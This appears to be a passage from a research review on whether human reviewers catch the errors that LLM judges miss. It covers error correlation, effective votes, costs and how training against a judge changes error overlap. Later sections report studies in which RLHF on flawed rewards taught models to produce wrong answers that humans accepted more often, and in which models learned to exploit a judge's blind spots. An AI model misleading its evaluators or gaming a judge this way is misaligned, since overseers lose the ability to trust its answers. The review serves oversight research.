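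A researcher could measure difficulty by having a separate group of people review the same answers and using their error rate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* similarly measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained little of the overlap between LLM judges. Other measures, such as the number of steps in the solution or how long an expert needs to check it, don't rely on verdicts.

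A rough measure of difficulty leaves much of the overlap unexplained. Suppose the developer's measure labels a fifth of the easy answers hard and a fifth of the hard answers easy. Phi is then 0.34 among the answers she labels easy and 0.24 among those she labels hard, even though the reviewers' errors are independent once true difficulty is known. Her measure is right 80% of the time but removes only 36% of the excess joint error. Sorting by dataset accounted for about half of the overlap in Xu and colleagues' study and little of it in Shi and colleagues'. Dataset is an even rougher measure of difficulty, so the overlap that remains within datasets could also come from difficulty.

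Using other people's error rates to measure difficulty can also hide a shared habit. Finding the average speed of the van that drives out at 40 km/h and back at 60 takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but many people may answer 50 km/h. If most of the separate group did so, the developer would label the question "hard" and attribute to difficulty a mistake that people and the judge make for the same reason.

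Comparing an error rate with guessing can sometimes show whether a question is hard or draws people to a wrong answer, which the error rate alone can't show. People guessing between two options should be right about half the time. If nine in ten get it wrong, something is drawing them to the wrong option. The comparison is less useful for accept-or-reject verdicts, because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything will also miss nine wrong answers in ten.

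### When both choose the same wrong option

When two reviewers both miss a question with several wrong options, researchers can check whether they chose the same one, as Kim and colleagues did with pairs of models. Two people who don't know the answer to a hard question have no particular reason to choose the same wrong option. If there are three equally attractive wrong options, they should match about a third of the time. If they match much more often than that, difficulty alone does not explain it.

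The right baseline for matching wrong answers is seldom a third, though, because one wrong option usually attracts more reviewers than the others. If reviewers who err pick the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent reviewers will match on 54% of their shared errors. That match rate would still be evidence that both are drawn to the same option, but not that they think more alike than any other pair. A faulty answer key can also produce matches.

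Like Goel and colleagues, Li, Yu and Li (2026) object in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* to records that show only who was right and who was wrong. They had 32 models label sentence pairs in three tasks. The panel was worth about two independent votes when measured by such records. It was worth 4.2 to 6.5 people by a second measure, based on how much the models' departures from the spread of human labels differed from one another.

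The choice of wrong label can't explain all of that difference. One of the three tasks had only two labels, so there was only one way to be wrong, yet its figure was 6.5, the highest of the three. Much of the difference must come from comparing the models with the full spread of human labels rather than with a single correct one.

Accept-or-reject verdicts also allow only one kind of miss, accepting a wrong answer. Researchers could get around this by having each reviewer solve the question first, without seeing the answer under review. If a person and a judge both work out 50 km/h for the van and later accept an answer of 50, difficulty alone doesn't explain the shared miss well. A stricter version would give them several wrong answers to the same question. If they mostly accept the one that matches their own mistake and reject the others, the question's difficulty can't explain the difference,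 because the question is the same each time.

### The same wording trips up people and models

The best evidence that people and models can go wrong in the same way comes from questions about everyday events. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, since turning around doesn't move Ali or the painting. The researchers gave the scenarios to 46 language models and to 142 people recruited online. Each person answered 55 of them.

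People were right 71% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, favoured the correct completion. This was the closest match among the models, and it shows that people and Gemma found the same types of question hard. The correlation doesn't by itself show that they reasoned alike, because two reviewers with independent errors would produce the same pattern if some topics were harder for everyone.

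Scenarios that differ in a single irrelevant word provide stronger evidence. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly say that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaces the coffee, fewer than 1% correctly say that the stew gets colder. The logic is the same in both, so the stew version is no harder, and guessing would produce far more than 1% correct answers. Across 96 variants of this kind, people's accuracy correlated at 0.40 with Gemma's preference for the correct completion, so the details that misled people tended to mislead the model too.

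The stew question also shows how fragile such evidence can be. Many readers may assume that someone who turns on a stove with stew nearby is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. If nearly everyone reads a question in a way its writer didn't intend, the answer key may be wrong, though people and models still read the question the same way.

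Inattention does not fully explain the human errors. In a second group, people saw some questions twice, and those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again (by a factor of 3.84, the researchers estimate). People who were merely confused should switch between options more often than that. The participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

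The resemblance between people and models would mean little if some participants were chatbots or had copied from one. Studdiford and Lupyan collected the main set of answers in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in online surveys became common. They also measured how closely each participant's answers tracked those of two language models. Chatbot users should have formed a separate cluster of unusually close matches, but Hartigan's dip test, which checks for more than one peak, gave no sign of one (D = 0.031, p = 0.433). With 142 participants, however, the test could easily miss a few chatbot users, or people who used one for only some of the questions.

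To find out why models resemble people, the researchers switched off some of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Switching off the heads that responded most to irrelevant details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, reduced the model's resemblance to people much faster than switching off heads at random. Switching off the heads that responded to the relevant relation, such as north or south, reduced the resemblance less than the random choice did. This supports the view that the shared errors come from matching familiar patterns. But switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details also made the model less accurate, which could explain part of the lost resemblance, and the experiment can't show what goes on in people's minds.

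The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes that people make. That limits how many human errors an LLM judge built on such a model would share overall. We can infer little from it about the conditional miss rate, since people could still get wrong most of the 10% to 13% of questions that these models missed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning before answering questions that people got wrong more often, even among questions of the same type, so these questions may remain harder for a strong model.

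### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

People and models can also make the same kinds of mistake on different problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Solvers build the answer cell by cell, so there are very many ways to be wrong.

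The researchers tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer by having a language model propose small changes to a short program that solves the puzzle. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as the person or model. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

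The reconstructed rules of both people and models tended to be simpler than the correct one and often fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to apply the right operation based on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the shape that differs from the others should turn red, but some people coloured the shape on the right, which happened to work in the first two examples. Such mistakes made up 45% of the reconstructed human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models', depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

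LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the operations in the reconstructed programs. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random model error as more model-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Errors compared with human errors | Classifier score |
|---|---|
| All models together | 0.65–0.69 |
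| Models less accurate than people | 0.68–0.77 |
| Models more accurate than people | 0.57–0.63, not reliably above chance |

The errors of the more accurate models were the hardest to tell from human ones. This is suggestive, but the method makes errors look somewhat alike. It can reconstruct only rules a few changes away from the correct one, so it excludes the strangest mistakes by both people and models. The classifiers also received little more than counts of operations, and the comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made errors.

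People and models also failed on partly different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. If the same puzzles were hard for everyone, these correlations should have been about the same, apart from noise in the human success rates. Evidently, much of what makes a puzzle hard for a model doesn't make it hard for a person.

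This second result matters more for a two-stage check than whether the person and the judge make similar kinds of mistakes. A person who tends to pick the wrong feature, as the judge does, is still useful if they make that mistake on different items.

Longer reasoning also helped a lot, at least for models. GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles when it reasoned briefly and 72% when it reasoned at length, and its wrong rules became less oversimplified. More reasoning could therefore remove many of the errors it made when reasoning briefly, and this remedy suits misses that come from hard items.

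### Answers that are hard to grade

Both of those studies had people solve problems. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people graded models' answers, which is much closer to what a human reviewer does. Volunteers from 62 communities wrote riddles about their own cultures, and language models tried to solve them. Native speakers and two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then graded many of the answers. For 4,018 answers, a second native speaker gave an independent grade.

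When the two LLM judges disagreed about whether an answer was fully correct, the two people disagreed 27% of the time. That is 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed (about 3%). If the two people err independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 16% of the time where the judges disagree and under 2% where they agree. So some answers are much harder to grade than others, for both people and LLM judges.

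A developer who sends human raters only the answers on which two LLM judges disagree is therefore sending them the answers people also find hardest. The raters may still be more accurate than either judge, but their accuracy on ordinary answers will poorly predict their accuracy on these.

Disagreement can also mean an answer has no clear grade. For example, an answer may name a book when the riddle asks for its author, and graders differed on when to give partial credit. More skilled reviewers, or reviewers of a different kind, won't settle these cases, but a clearer grading rule might.

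The study couldn't test whether people and the judges accepted the same wrong answers, because it used the human grades as the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors and were most lenient toward the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Checking for disagreement between the judges would not have caught these errors.

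### From solving problems to judging answers

If a person and an LLM judge would make the same mistake when solving a problem, this leads to a shared miss only if the answer under review contains that mistake. This may often be the case, because another language model usually wrote the answer. In LeGris and colleagues' study, models tended to fail on the same puzzles as one another, so a judge is likely to see many wrong answers to questions it would also get wrong. People's failures followed a different pattern, which should help them catch some of those answers.

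Judging an answer can be easier than solving the puzzle. Among the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct, only 1.7% came from a rule that fitted every example. In the rest, the rule failed on at least one example that the solver could see. A reviewer who knew the rule and tried it on each example would catch nearly all of these errors, even if they couldn't solve the puzzle.

People don't always check a rule against every example. On one half of the puzzles, of the human rules that fitted only some of the examples, 41% fitted the first one or more and then failed. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may go through the examples in order and stop once the rule seems good enough. A human reviewer or LLM judge that stops early when checking a model's answer will accept a rule that fails on the last example.

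Reading a finished answer can also cause new errors. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 correctly solved a question about book prices on its own but made an error when grading answers to it. A test of its problem-solving alone wouldn't have revealed that error.

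## Whether a person is a better second check than another model

A second model costs much less than a person, so human review is worth paying for only if people catch enough errors that the model would miss.

### The same questions, answered by people and by Gemini

In Shi and colleagues' data, people, Sonnet and Gemini all answered the same 3,163 test questions. The two models' errors were more strongly correlated with each other (phi = 0.60) than either model's errors were with the human committees' (about 0.41). Oracle selection, which picks the correct answer whenever either member of a pair gives it, would score 74.9% with the two models, 78.1% with people and Gemini, and 79.1% with people and Sonnet.

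The other figures below follow from those ceilings and from each source's own accuracy. Sonnet is the first reviewer in every row.

| Second source | Accuracy alone | Phi with Sonnet | Right where Sonnet is wrong | Wrong where Sonnet is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of three people | 64.6% | 0.41 | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini | 64.9% | 0.60 | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| One person | 58.9% | 0.33 | 11.7% | 19.8% |

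Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate, so comparing them is a fair test of independence. Sonnet got 330 of every 1,000 questions wrong. The committees got 121 of those right, and Gemini got 79. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

Mixing easy and hard datasets doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on 25.1% of the questions, 11.8 points more than if their errors had been independent within each dataset. For Sonnet and the committees, the excess was 7.5 points.

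But the committees were also wrong more often than Gemini on items Sonnet got right. When only one of Sonnet and the committee was right, it was the committee 45% of the time. The corresponding figure for Gemini was 44%. So a committee's objection is hardly better evidence against Sonnet than Gemini's is. The committees object more often, which helps a developer who has the means to settle the extra disagreements.

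The last row shows Shi and colleagues' results for individual raters, weighted by dataset size. One rater corrects nearly as many of Sonnet's errors as a committee does but wrongly contradicts Sonnet far more often. The committee's two extra raters mostly remove these wrong objections.

People's advantage over a second model may be smaller on outright misses. On the SafeAgentBench tasks described earlier, people correctly refused a net 46 more unsafe tasks than Sonnet but only 12 more than Gemini. If both counts cover the same tasks, Gemini correctly refused 34 more than Sonnet. A Gemini veto would therefore have stopped at least 34 of the unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, which is at least 70% as many as the 48 that people would have stopped. By the same arithmetic, it would have blocked at least 13 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, compared with 15 for people.

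### What a second vote is worth

The effective number of votes puts such correlations on a more intuitive scale. Suppose *k* reviewers have equal error rates and every pair has the same phi. Averaging their votes reduces the random variation in the result, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. The variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k* times that of one reviewer. With *n* independent reviewers, it would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

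*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Two reviewers are worth 2 / (1 + φ) votes. Adding a human committee to a model, with a phi of 0.41, gives 1.42 votes, while adding a second model, with a phi of 0.60, gives 1.25. It would take four models to reach 1.43 votes if every pair had a phi of 0.60, as Sonnet and Gemini do, and no number of such models could exceed 1/0.60, or 1.67.

The formula for the effective number of votes ignores accuracy. Two raters who answered by flipping coins would make independent errors and count as two full votes. The single rater in the table above has a phi of 0.33 with Sonnet, so the two are worth 1.50 votes. That is more than Sonnet and a committee are worth, even though the committee makes more useful corrections and fewer harmful ones. The effective number of votes is a reasonable guide only when the candidates for second reviewer are about equally accurate, as Gemini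 and the committees were.

### A panel of nine models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to nine models from seven developers. On three datasets, the models judged how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The most common of 100 human labels for each item counted as correct. On the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses, and their choices were compared with a fixed answer key.

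| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The last column shows how accurate the majority would have been if the same nine judges had erred independently. To estimate this for MNLI, the study measured how often each judge gave each label when a given label was correct. It then simulated 10,000 votes per item, drawing each judge's label at random from those rates, independently of the others. The real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one.

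The simulation accounts for difficulty by using separate rates for items on which the human annotators disagreed a little, a moderate amount or a lot. This adjustment explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. In another test, shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average phi from 0.39 to 0.06. Annotator disagreement is a rough measure of difficulty, so it probably understates difficulty's role, but difficulty would have to explain far more of the overlap to change the conclusion about the panel.

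Even when all nine judges gave the same label, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

Results for pairs of models matter more to a developer choosing one second reviewer than results for the whole panel. An average pair of these models was worth 1.45 votes on MNLI, slightly more than the 1.42 for Sonnet and a human committee in Shi and colleagues' study. But pairs varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a phi of 0.16, which makes them worth 1.72 votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most similar of all 36 pairs, had a phi of 0.60.

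Shi and colleagues also paired a Claude Sonnet with a Gemini and also got 0.60, so they may have compared people with an unusually weak second model. Because the two studies used different tasks and answer keys, we can't tell whether Llama would have matched the human committees on Shi and colleagues' questions. Still, one pair of models is thin evidence for how people compare with second models in general.

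A larger panel did better with a similar overlap in errors. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check product details such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' average error correlation was 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was more accurate than any single judge, and an expert who reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none. The comparison with single judges is biased towards the panel, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the majority agreed with them. Still, about two and a half effective votes can be enough on one task and nearly useless on another, as in the nine-judge study.

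Scarinci and colleagues also found that three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. A developer who wants a cheap second check should therefore try a different model before rewriting the prompt.

### Why the human panels look so independent

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. The study simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100 and treating them as the verdicts of ten people. The result is therefore weaker support for human review than it appears.

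If 60 of the 100 annotators chose the majority label, each simulated person errs on that item 40% of the time, independently of the others. Their errors are linked only because annotators disagree more on some items than on others. No simulated person has habits that carry over from one item to the next.

The answer key is the majority label from the same pool of people, so a mistake that most of them make is counted as correct. On AlphaNLI, which has only two labels, no more than half of the annotators can be marked wrong on any item, because the key would then switch to the other label. This limit alone keeps phi between two simulated people below 0.5. The models have no similar limit and can all be wrong on the same item.

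So the human figures measure how widely people's labels spread around their own majority. They don't measure whether people catch a model's errors. Measuring that would require phi between people and models, and an answer key that doesn't come from the same people. The study leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

There is better evidence that models share errors with one another. Kim and colleagues analysed 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

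Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. On the four-option questions where the average match rate was 60%, sharing a developer added about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a match rate of about 74%, even for models from different companies. So a stronger second model makes fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match the judge's.

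Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the other models against its own answers. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

Goel and colleagues, in the paper on oversight mentioned earlier, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same answer on 65.3% of questions, mostly because both were right. If they instead agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can detect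 similarity that doesn't show in their final answers.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests whether LLM judges make different mistakes from Jev, a different kind of model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. Three LLM judges reviewed the 84 items on which Jev was most confidently wrong, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated its error. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often the judges gave the same wrong verdict on comparable items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

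Those figures overstate the overlap on ordinary errors because they cover only the most confident ones. When all of Jev's errors are counted, the judges still repeated them more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets of graded ratings and by 9 points on the other. Some of the repeats may reflect disagreement among the human raters, as with the automatic grader from the same study discussed earlier.

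In another of the study's tests, Jev served as a cheap first judge and passed only its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. This cut the cost by more than half on most of the test sets. But even with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Adding the second model caught few extra errors because Jev kept its confident verdicts, and where those were wrong, the LLM judges would also have been wrong. This doesn't show that people would have done better, since their ratings were the answer key.

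### When accuracy outweighs independence

A second model can make up for its similarity to the first by being more accurate. Suppose an LLM judge misses 200 of 1,000 wrong answers, and a person misses 300. If *q* and *m* are the two miss rates, the share that gets past both is

*qm* + φ√(*q*(1 − *q*)*m*(1 − *m*))

With a phi of 0.41, as in Shi and colleagues' data, 135 wrong answers get past the judge and the person. Here is how a second model would do with a phi of 0.60:

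| Second model's miss rate | Wrong answers that get past both models |
|---|---|
| 30% | 170 |
| 25% | 154 |
| 20% | 136 |
| 15% | 116 |
| 10% | 92 |

If the second model has the same miss rate as the person, it lets 35 more errors through. The two let the same number through when the model misses just under 20%. In this example, the person's greater independence makes up for a miss rate about ten points higher than the model's.

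Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that phi may rise as the second model improves, which would lower the break-even point. But a second model that misses less than 13% of the wrong answers beats this person however similar the two models are, because it leaves fewer than 130 shared misses even if the judge also misses every one of them.

By the same calculation, a second model with a phi of 0.60 would need an accuracy of about 74%, nine points higher than Gemini's, to correct as many of Sonnet's errors as the human committees did in Shi and colleagues' study. A stronger model released since then may already be that accurate.

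But a developer who has a model that good should make it the first judge. Suppose the new model misses only 10% of the wrong answers in the invented example. If the old judge does the second check, 92 errors get past both, as in the last row of the table. If the person does it instead, and phi between the person and the new judge is still 0.41, 86 errors get past both. So even when a new model is a better second check on the old judge than the person is, the person can still be the better second check once the new model judges first. The advantage is small, though, because the person catches only 14 of the new judge's 100 misses.

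All these comparisons assume that the person and the model reject equally many correct answers.

### Expertise, fatigue and cost

A second model has to catch more errors to beat an expert than to beat a non-expert. If the person in the example missed 20% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, with the same phi, 106 errors would get past both the judge and the person, and a second model would have to miss less than 13% of the wrong answers to do better. Most of the raters in Shi and colleagues' study were not experts, so its results may understate what a specialist could add.

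However, a model can sometimes meet an expert's standards. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* reports on a test with 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three specialists and four models answered questions about each paper they reviewed. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. Two Gemini models were more lenient, often accepting that a paper met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer when the specialists did not. A specialist might catch a Gemini judge's leniency, but GPT-5 might catch much of it too. The study measures agreement with experts and has no separate answer key, so it can't show which errors the experts and models shared.

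Fatigue makes a person a worse check and can make them look more independent of the judge. Suppose the person in the original example gets tired and accepts a fifth of the answers without reading them. Their miss rate rises from 30% to 44%, and the errors that get past both reviewers rise from 135 to 148. But phi falls from 0.41 to 0.30, because the lapses are unrelated to the judge's errors. None of these studies measured fatigue. Shi and colleagues planned sessions of about an hour and did not estimate the effect of question order.

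The strongest argument for a second model is cost. Scarinci and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per verdict, while Shi and colleagues paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour, or 25 cents a minute. If each rating took a minute, a committee of three would cost $750 per 1,000 questions, compared with about $5 for five attempts per question by a model at Scarinci and colleagues' price. The committees corrected 42 more of Sonnet's errors per 1,000 questions than Gemini did, so each extra correction would cost about $18. Using one person would lower that to about $6, but someone would have to deal with many more mistaken objections. A model would cost more to run on long transcripts than on product listings, but even at ten times the price, the committee's extra corrections would still cost about $17 each.

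A developer can also use both a second model and a committee. Per 1,000 questions, the committees were right on 121 of Sonnet's errors and Gemini was right on 79, so at least 42 of the committees' corrections must be on questions that both models got wrong. Adding a committee after the second model would bring between 42 and 121 further corrections for the same $750, or roughly $6 to $18 each. That is expensive for grading casual chat, but worthwhile when a missed error could lead a robot to start a fire.

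## Whether human independence survives optimisation and raters' own use of AI

A committee's extra corrections are worth paying for only while people keep making them, and each overlap figure so far describes one set of answers and one group of raters at one time. The overlap could change later because developers train models to satisfy LLM judges, which changes the wrong answers that people see. It could also change because raters may ask a language model for help, and their nominally human verdicts would then include that model's errors.

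### What training against a judge leaves behind

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This favours correct answers that the judge recognises, but also wrong answers that it accepts over those it rejects, so the judge's misses make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Picking the judge's highest-rated answer from several drafts has the same effect without any training.

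In the invented audit from earlier, the judge misses 200 of 1,000 wrong answers. People catch 35% of those 200 and 79% of the other 800, which comes to 70% overall. Suppose training multiplies the odds that a wrong answer is one the judge accepts, and changes nothing else:

| Odds multiplied by | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers people catch | Wrong answers that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
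| 1 (no training) | 20% | 70% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 44% | 52% |
| No limit | 100% | 35% | 65% |

People catch each kind of error as reliably as they did before. Their overall catch rate falls towards 35% only because they see more of the errors they often miss. If their misses were independent of the judge's, they would still catch 70% however long training lasted.

Training usually also makes wrong answers rarer, which helps the developer. But if training multiplies the odds by 16, the number of wrong answers has to fall by three quarters for the number that get past both reviewers to stay the same.

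The share of the judge's misses that people catch can fall below 35% if the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, because training then favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose half of the judge's 200 misses score very high and the other half barely pass. If what persuades the judge also persuades people, people might catch 20 of the 100 high-scoring errors and 50 of the others. Once training leaves only high-scoring errors, people catch 20%.

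People's catch rate can also rise. If the judge gives its highest scores to something people dislike, such as padding, people might catch 50 of the high-scoring errors and 20 of the others, and their catch rate would rise to 50%. A shared cue that makes little difference on ordinary answers can therefore matter a lot after training.

### Which of a judge's mistakes reach new questions

The table assumes that a model learns a general tendency to produce answers the judge wrongly accepts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested how far such learning generalises. Yue and Vance trained two small language models, in 814 runs, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with different graders supplying the reward.

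When a model gave wrong answers to the training questions, the judge that had trained it accepted them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorised specific wrong answers to specific questions. This suggests that training selects strongly for a judge's individual misses on the training questions, but only weakly on other questions.

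The form of an answer did carry over to new questions, where a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer ones in all eight runs. This matters for human review because features such as length might sway people too, but Yue and Vance didn't test that. Their 91 crowd annotators checked whether the answer labels were right, and nobody measured how many of the judge's misses people would have caught.

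A judge's tendency to reject correct answers to a whole kind of question also carried over to the model it trained. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model gave the right capital 94% of the time. A person checking the model's answers for errors would find nothing to correct in those refusals, so human review at the end can't undo this kind of damage.

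The answers were short and came from small models, and a penalty during training kept those models close to their original versions. A model has many more ways to raise its score from a judge when answers are long, so the 3-point figure may not hold for long answers.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment with time-limited raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model on an imperfect reward affects humans' failure to spot wrong answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on rewards based on human judgements.

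In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to pick the right option. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. For the passages, the ground truth came from readers without a time limit. For the programs, it came from a full set of tests.

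The researchers used three rewards that imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

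Here is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on verdicts about arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the training mainly made their wrong answers harder to catch. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, the model therefore chose the same wrong option both times, and only its argument changed. After training, people who read these arguments accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

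Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people rate the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Human false acceptance rose much less than it did with the flawed reward. This is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the larger rise. In the reading task, however, the comparison makes the raters look slightly better than they were. Training on correctness did not reward better arguments, and raters often found the model's arguments so unconvincing that they answered "not sure", which counted as not accepting the answer.

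### A replication with a different result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which first appeared in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never received the passages at all, so they had no way to check whether an answer was correct. As a result, the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, and there was almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument.

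Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. With roughly the original setup, they again found that accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

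Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also shorten texts to save computing power. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. On that defence, the result applies only to judges that can't check what they are grading. Such judges exist, since developers often use LLM judges where there is no reference answer.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their replication doesn't show that people's miss rate stays the same under a better setup. Accuracy could rise while the remaining errors became more convincing, though having fewer errors would partly make up for that. If people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, as in the original study, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the wrong answers they accept would still fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 questions.

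Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the more reliable human result, though it comes from only ten raters.

Two other recent papers are relevant to the question but don't answer it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating above 80%, while misleading statements became more common in a test about shopping advice. Raters can give a perfect rating for tone or helpfulness, so that share doesn't measure how often they missed a wrong answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared several LLM judges with human annotators on 100 answers from each of two stages of training, and no judge accepted an answer that the annotators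 had rejected. But the judges could see the correct answer, and the paper treated the human verdicts as correct, so the comparison couldn't show which wrong answers both had missed.

None of these studies had people and an LLM judge separately grade the same answers, before and after a model was trained against that judge, with an independent answer key. Wen and colleagues show that people can miss more errors after training, and Yue and Vance show how a judge can come to accept more of them, but no one has measured how much the errors missed by people and by the judge come to overlap.

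### How often paid raters use AI

Training changes the answers, and raters can also change if they start using AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They flagged participants who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI.

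They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

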